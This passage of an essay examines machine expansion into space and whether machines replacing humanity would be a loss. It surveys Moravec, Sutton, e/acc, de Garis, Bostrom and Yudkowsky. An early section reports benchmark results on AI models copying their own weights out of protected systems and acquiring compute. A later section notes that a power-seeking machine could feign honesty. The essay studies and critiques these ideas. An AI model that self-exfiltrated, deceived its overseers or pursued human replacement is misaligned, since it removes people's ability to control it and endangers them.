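Ivliev also concludes that no old civilisation with self-sustaining industry in space ever arose near enough to reach us, because we would otherwise expect to find its probes. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, because if the probes are small, inactive and few, nobody has searched the Solar System well enough to rule them out. He accepts that undetected probes are possible but thinks absence is the simpler explanation, since hidden probes would require every old civilisation to remain undetected.

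### What present systems can do

Present AI systems offer some evidence about copying, though only of software. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks self-replication into parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying the AI's own program out of a protected system, installing it elsewhere and keeping it running. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of the 20 in their hardest form. The models tested could rent computers online but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put success on its self-replication tests at 60 percent in 2025, up from 5 percent in 2023. Stronger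 models released since then would probably do better.

Incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions are relevant to whether people can keep control of AI on Earth, but they provide almost no evidence about whether machines could settle another star system.

Copying software is easy because humans have already built the computers. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. To copy itself, a probe on an asteroid would have to find ore, refine it, and manufacture its own tools, motors and chips. An AI that copied itself onto every computer on Earth would not increase the number of computers, and it would still depend on people for electricity and spare parts.

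According to Ivliev, humans still lack a system that can repair or copy itself away from Earth without regular supplies, a facility on another world that AI has run for decades, and any means of launching a probe to another star. Orbital data centres would not change this as long as factories on Earth made all their parts. He guesses that self-sustaining industry in space is 50 to 200 years away, but admits that nobody can predict the date with confidence.

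Better AI could bring the date forward by designing the machinery faster, but it would still have to test it. If building and testing each generation of a factory takes a year, 30 generations take 30 years, however quickly the AI designs them. Simulations could replace some tests, but probably not tests of how a bearing wears over decades in lunar dust.

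## Moral argument: whether replacement by machines would be a loss

Calling machine expansion a threat assumes that it would be bad for machines to take humanity's place. Several well-known AI researchers disagree. They see machines as humanity's heirs and think we should be proud if they fill the galaxy.

People who object may have any of four harms in mind. Machines could kill people who want to go on living. They could end the human line, which wouldn't require killing anyone if people stopped having children. They could replace conscious minds with machines that feel nothing. They could also prevent life from developing on other worlds. An outcome can involve some of these harms without the others:

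| Outcome | Kills the living | Ends the human line | Leaves nobody conscious | Prevents life elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious machines kill humanity and use up the galaxy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conscious machines do the same | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| People stop having children and leave the Solar System to conscious machines, which stay there | No | Yes | No | No |
| Humans keep the Earth and conscious machines use up the rest of the galaxy | No | No | No | Yes |

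### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known case for machines succeeding humans in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He describes a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s Mind Children*), but he did not mean this as a warning. Humans already pass on much of their knowledge through language, books and computers instead of genes, and he thought machines would carry on this inheritance without us.

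In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) describes how the handover might happen. Taxes on fully automated companies would fund a pension for nearly everyone, eventually from birth. Voters would keep the companies obedient through laws built into their software. Anyone who wanted to become a much more powerful machine would have to give up legal status as a human and leave the Earth. These emigrants would compete in space with machines left behind by bankrupt companies, and some would travel on to other stars.

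Humans could then live comfortably on Earth, at least for a while. But Moravec expects the built-in laws to matter less in space as machines there redesign themselves and absorb neighbours that fall behind. He suggests law-abiding companies could defend the Earth. This defence might not last long. If industry in space doubled every year and industry on Earth every ten years, then after 30 years space industry would have grown a billionfold and Earth industry only eightfold. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, describes Moravec's arrangement as only temporarily stable.

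Copying human minds into computers might not save the human line either. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) expects such minds to compete badly with AIs because they would waste resources on simulated bodies and surroundings. To keep up, they would replace parts of themselves with programs bought from AIs until nothing human was left. Each replacement could be voluntary and still lead to a result that nobody wanted.

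### Sutton's argument for accepting succession

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), thinks succession from humans to AI is inevitable, though he allows that the successors could be humans enhanced with AI. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that humanity has no single authority that could decide how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

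He encourages people to see this as a great step for the universe, comparable to the formation of stars and the beginning of life. Living things can reproduce without understanding how they work, whereas designers can understand the minds they make and change them. In a summary of a talk, Sutton, in *The future of AI*, recommends embracing AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He has also warned against keeping AIs in an inferior position, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

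Sutton accepts that succession could turn out badly even if it is inevitable. Patel agrees with the four reasons but objects that treating AIs as our offspring doesn't make them safe. The Nazis were human, he says, and we would still worry about handing power to a generation of them. Sutton replies that most people have never had much control over the future and that humanity's record is poor. He adds that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with succession being inevitable, because people would be unable to refuse it.

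Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) compares AIs to future humans living in space. People on Earth and in space might one day be rivals, but evolution gives nobody today a general reason to favour one group of descendants over the other. The article argues that the same is true of humans and AIs. But unlike AIs, both groups of humans would carry our genes. If genes don't matter, we need to know what the descendants would be like, which we can't learn from calling them children.

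### Growth as a moral goal

The effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Beff, the pseudonym of one of its founders, bases this aim on physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He argues that matter tends to organise itself so that it captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder. He sees life and intelligence as products of this tendency, and wants people to help it along by following the "will of the universe". He has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and thinks intelligence will have to move to other materials to reach the stars. Supporters often describe the goal as climbing the Kardashev scale.

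But something isn't good just because matter tends to do it. A thick cloud of dust around a star could absorb the same light as a Dyson swarm and radiate the same heat, producing just as much entropy without any thought. Beff also wants the energy to serve intelligence and growth, but we can't learn from thermodynamics why those are good or whose they should be. A reader of his notes imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will feed other living things. Another reader, commenting on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, likes "Kardashev maxxing" but doesn't consider it the greatest good.

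### De Garis's war

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expects this disagreement to cause a war. He has written about the subject since 1989, when he drafted *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). "Artilect", short for artificial intellect, is his word for a machine with godlike intelligence. In *The Artilect War*, he divides humanity into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, Terrans, who oppose them, and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves. He predicts that late this century the Terrans will attack before the machines become too powerful, the Cosmists will be ready, and billions of people will die.

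He gets the figure by extending a graph of deaths in major wars, which rise from one million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three wars are far too few to support such a forecast. He also asks his audiences whether humanity should build artilects, or godlike machines, despite the risk of extinction. The split is usually between 40/60 and 60/40, but people who attend such talks are unlikely to be typical.

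Cosmists think human concerns are tiny beside the universe, and that creating a higher form of being would give life a religious purpose. They also argue that curiosity, commerce and military rivalry make artilects almost impossible to stop, but these motives don't show that people should build them.

The Terrans' best argument is that Cosmists would be risking the lives of people who never agreed to the risk. De Garis expects the Terrans to conclude that killing a few million Cosmists is justified if it saves billions of people. But he also expects such an attack to start a war that kills billions. If the war killed half of humanity, attacking would reduce the expected deaths among people now alive only if the attack succeeded and artilects would otherwise have had more than an even chance of killing everyone.

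### Consent and the rights of the living

In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell mentions people who would like intelligent machines to replace humans altogether. He disagrees and adds, "we could take a vote on that". A vote would show what most people want, but it would not give the majority the right to end everyone else's lives.

This objection holds even if the machines were better than us. A brilliant person has no right to kill an ordinary one for their organs, and a machine with a richer mental life would have no more right to kill humans to take their sunlight.

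An objection based on consent is weaker if the human line ends peacefully. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) recounts a researcher's story of a dinner in Silicon Valley. The host told his guests that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead. People who chose this for themselves would violate nobody's right to life. We might still regret the end of families, languages and traditions that past generations hoped would continue, but that loss is different in kind from killing.

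### A civilisation with nobody in it

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined a society with astonishing wealth and technology but nobody conscious to enjoy it, which he called "a Disneyland without children". If only conscious beings can have lives that go well or badly, such a civilisation would have no value in itself, however many stars it used.

Moravec expected machines to become conscious, and thought that their internal models of the world were the beginnings of awareness. His standard was low, since he also attributed a kind of consciousness to the chess programs of 1992. Beff says "zombie" intelligence need not worry us, because it would lose out to conscious rivals. A reader of Beff's notes asks why a system would need felt experience to optimise anything. Selection acts on what a machine does, so if an unconscious machine could do the same work with less energy,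 competition would favour it. The same objection applies to Dougan's claim that unconscious machines would not colonise the galaxy.

Theories of consciousness conflict on whether machines could be conscious. Functionalists think that the right organisation is enough for consciousness, whether the system is made of cells or chips. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical structure of cause and effect, so an ordinary digital computer would have almost none even if it perfectly simulated a human brain. Behaviour can't settle the dispute, particularly for an AI that has learned from human writing how people describe their feelings.

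Keeping some biological minds would be a precaution against choosing the wrong theory of consciousness, and a machine civilisation would give up very little by sparing the Earth. Even if the machines were conscious, replacement by them would not necessarily be good, since a galaxy full of suffering minds would be worse than an empty one.

### Whether good values would survive by chance

Yudkowsky argued in his 2009 essay *Value Is Fragile* that a future would be almost worthless unless it inherited our values in considerable detail. For example, machines that inherited every human value except the dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

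The argument depends on whether each part of a good life has value on its own or only in combination with the others. Suppose human values have 20 parts, and machines inherit each one independently with a probability of 90 percent. If each part contributes equally to the value of the future, 90 percent of that value survives on average. If losing any one part destroys all the value, the chance of a good future is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and probably only some parts of human values are essential.

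The publisher's description of Moravec (1999), *Robot*, quotes him as expecting intelligent machines to "share our goals and values" because they will grow from us and learn our skills. In 1994 he had said that machines with very long memories would benefit from a reputation for decency. Training on human writing exposes AI to human values, but a machine can understand a value without adopting it. Reputation protects mainly those who have something to trade, and humans might have little to offer a superintelligence.

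Sutton points out that children always develop values that seem strange to their parents. Human values would keep changing without AI, so it isn't fair to compare machines with humans who stay as they are. But future humans would probably keep many of our basic feelings unless they redesigned themselves, whereas a machine might not start with any of them.

### Worthy successors

Some people would accept succession only by the right kind of machine. The podcaster Daniel Faggella explores this position in a series of interviews about what would make a "worthy successor" to humanity, including one with Sutton, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. Faggella's two main tests are whether the successor would be conscious and whether it would keep developing new abilities and forms of value. Patel suggests teaching AI to be honest and to refuse to pursue harmful goals, as we would teach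 children, without planning everything it will do. Sutton's requirement that change be voluntary could serve as another test.

None of these tests is sufficient alone. A conscious, creative machine could still kill everyone on Earth, and an honest one could be unconscious. Requiring a successor to pass every test would rule out both cases, but nobody can reliably measure machine consciousness, and a machine seeking power would have a reason to act honestly until it succeeded. The tests would also examine only the first generation, and its descendants might change. People who take this position therefore have good reason to avoid any irreversible transfer of power until better tests exist.

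### Astronomical waste

If expansion could create vast numbers of good lives, failing to expand might be one of the worst things that could happen. Bostrom (2003) estimates in *Astronomical Waste* that every century of delay in expanding through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, loses about 10³⁸ lives. He assumes that the supercluster has about 10¹³ stars, that each star could power 10⁴² computing operations per second, and that a human mind needs 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸, with each life lasting about a century.

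Nearly all of these lives would be simulated. If only biological humans can be conscious, Bostrom's alternative figure of 10 billion people per star gives 10²³ lives per century, a million billion times fewer.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour colonising space as soon as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of it. Reducing the chance of permanent failure by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of roughly that length.

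However, the delay must reduce the total risk. If humanity faced a 0.1 percent chance of extinction from other causes each year, about ten years of waiting would cancel the benefit. By Bostrom's argument, the best course is the one with the highest chance of eventual success, which may not be the slowest.

Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* describes accelerationists and effective altruists, the group most associated with Bostrom's argument, as having almost identical visions of the future. If accelerationists also want as many good lives as possible, they need to show that moving quickly adds almost no risk, because reaching that future a few years earlier has a comparatively tiny benefit.

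The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* notes that writers often use the phrase for the loss from failed or flawed expansion rather than from delay. Machine succession could belong in either category or neither. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently deprive it of most of its potential. Machines built here would also count as such life in this broad sense. If they killed every human and then created 10³⁸ happy minds per century, the result would be a success under a moral theory that only added up happiness.

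The loss from human extinction would also be smaller if others would use the same stars well. Bostrom acknowledges that other civilisations may colonise part of any large region before we could reach it. Peter (2007), in his own *Astronomical Waste*, suggests that people who haven't thought carefully about the Fermi paradox may overestimate how much of the universe is already occupied. If Hanson's grabby civilisations exist, though, one of them would eventually occupy the space humanity left empty.

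### People who will never exist

Many people reject the idea that we wrong someone by failing to create them. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people who exist or will exist. The 10³⁸ missing lives then don't count, because the people who would have lived them never exist. Extinction would still be terrible for its victims. Bostrom estimates that it would take an average of 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people alive when he wrote, a harm on a similar scale to disease and world poverty.

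The comparison changes if people alive today could benefit from very advanced technology, perhaps by living for millions of years. Bostrom thinks we should give this at least a 1 percent chance. Someone with a person-affecting view would then have a reason to want speed as well as safety. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. If the technology would save everyone still alive when it arrived, reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about 16 months, compared with Bostrom's figure of 10 million years.

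Both approaches have uncomfortable consequences. Counting every possible life can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one whose lives are wonderful. On a strict person-affecting view, a policy that ruined the Earth in 500 years might wrong nobody. Almost anything we do changes which people are later born, as Bostrom points out, so the people living on the ruined Earth would never have existed under a different policy.

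A common compromise is that we have no duty to create happy people but do have a duty not to create miserable ones. This can make expansion look worse than staying at home. If one in a billion of Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives per century were miserable, there would be 10²⁹ miserable lives per century, and on this view the happiness of the others would not justify creating those lives.

### Life on other worlds

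Human explorers could also prevent life elsewhere. The novelist Hugh Howey, in *That's Not Us in the Future*, predicts that humans will choose not to seed the galaxy, partly because doing so would reduce the universe's potential for diversity. He expects that as we progress morally, we will learn that what we have is enough. He may be right, but as with Hart's argument about motive, a few people who disagreed could begin the expansion anyway.

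What expanders would owe to a living world depends partly on what lives there. Intelligent aliens would have the same claim not to be killed as humans do, and animals that can suffer would have a claim not to be made to suffer. Microbes probably can't suffer, so the case for sparing them rests on the value of life itself, on what scientists could learn from them, or on what they might evolve into. Someone with a strict person-affecting view can't easily appeal to this last reason, because the intelligent beings that might evolve don't yet exist.

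An expanding civilization could probably protect existing life by giving up only a small share of the stars. If one star in a thousand had a living planet, it would have to leave 0.1 percent of stars untouched. Protecting places where life might begin later would require setting aside more, because nobody can identify those places reliably. But reserving even 1 percent of the Milky Way's stars would leave 2.5 billion untouched.

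Bringing Earth's life along might not be kinder. Ivliev's probes could carry genomes and rebuild ecosystems, but the new organisms might wipe out native microbes that the builders had not detected. Any animals among them would also bring hunger, disease and predation to places that had never had them.

Someone who only counted lives might think that even an inhabited star system should be dismantled. On Bostrom's figures, a star could power 10²⁵ simulated minds, so the loss of a planet with 10 billion aliens would seem small. But machines could use the same calculation to justify dismantling the Earth. If humans have rights that forbid this, then intelligent aliens have them too, and humans expanding into space would have to respect them.
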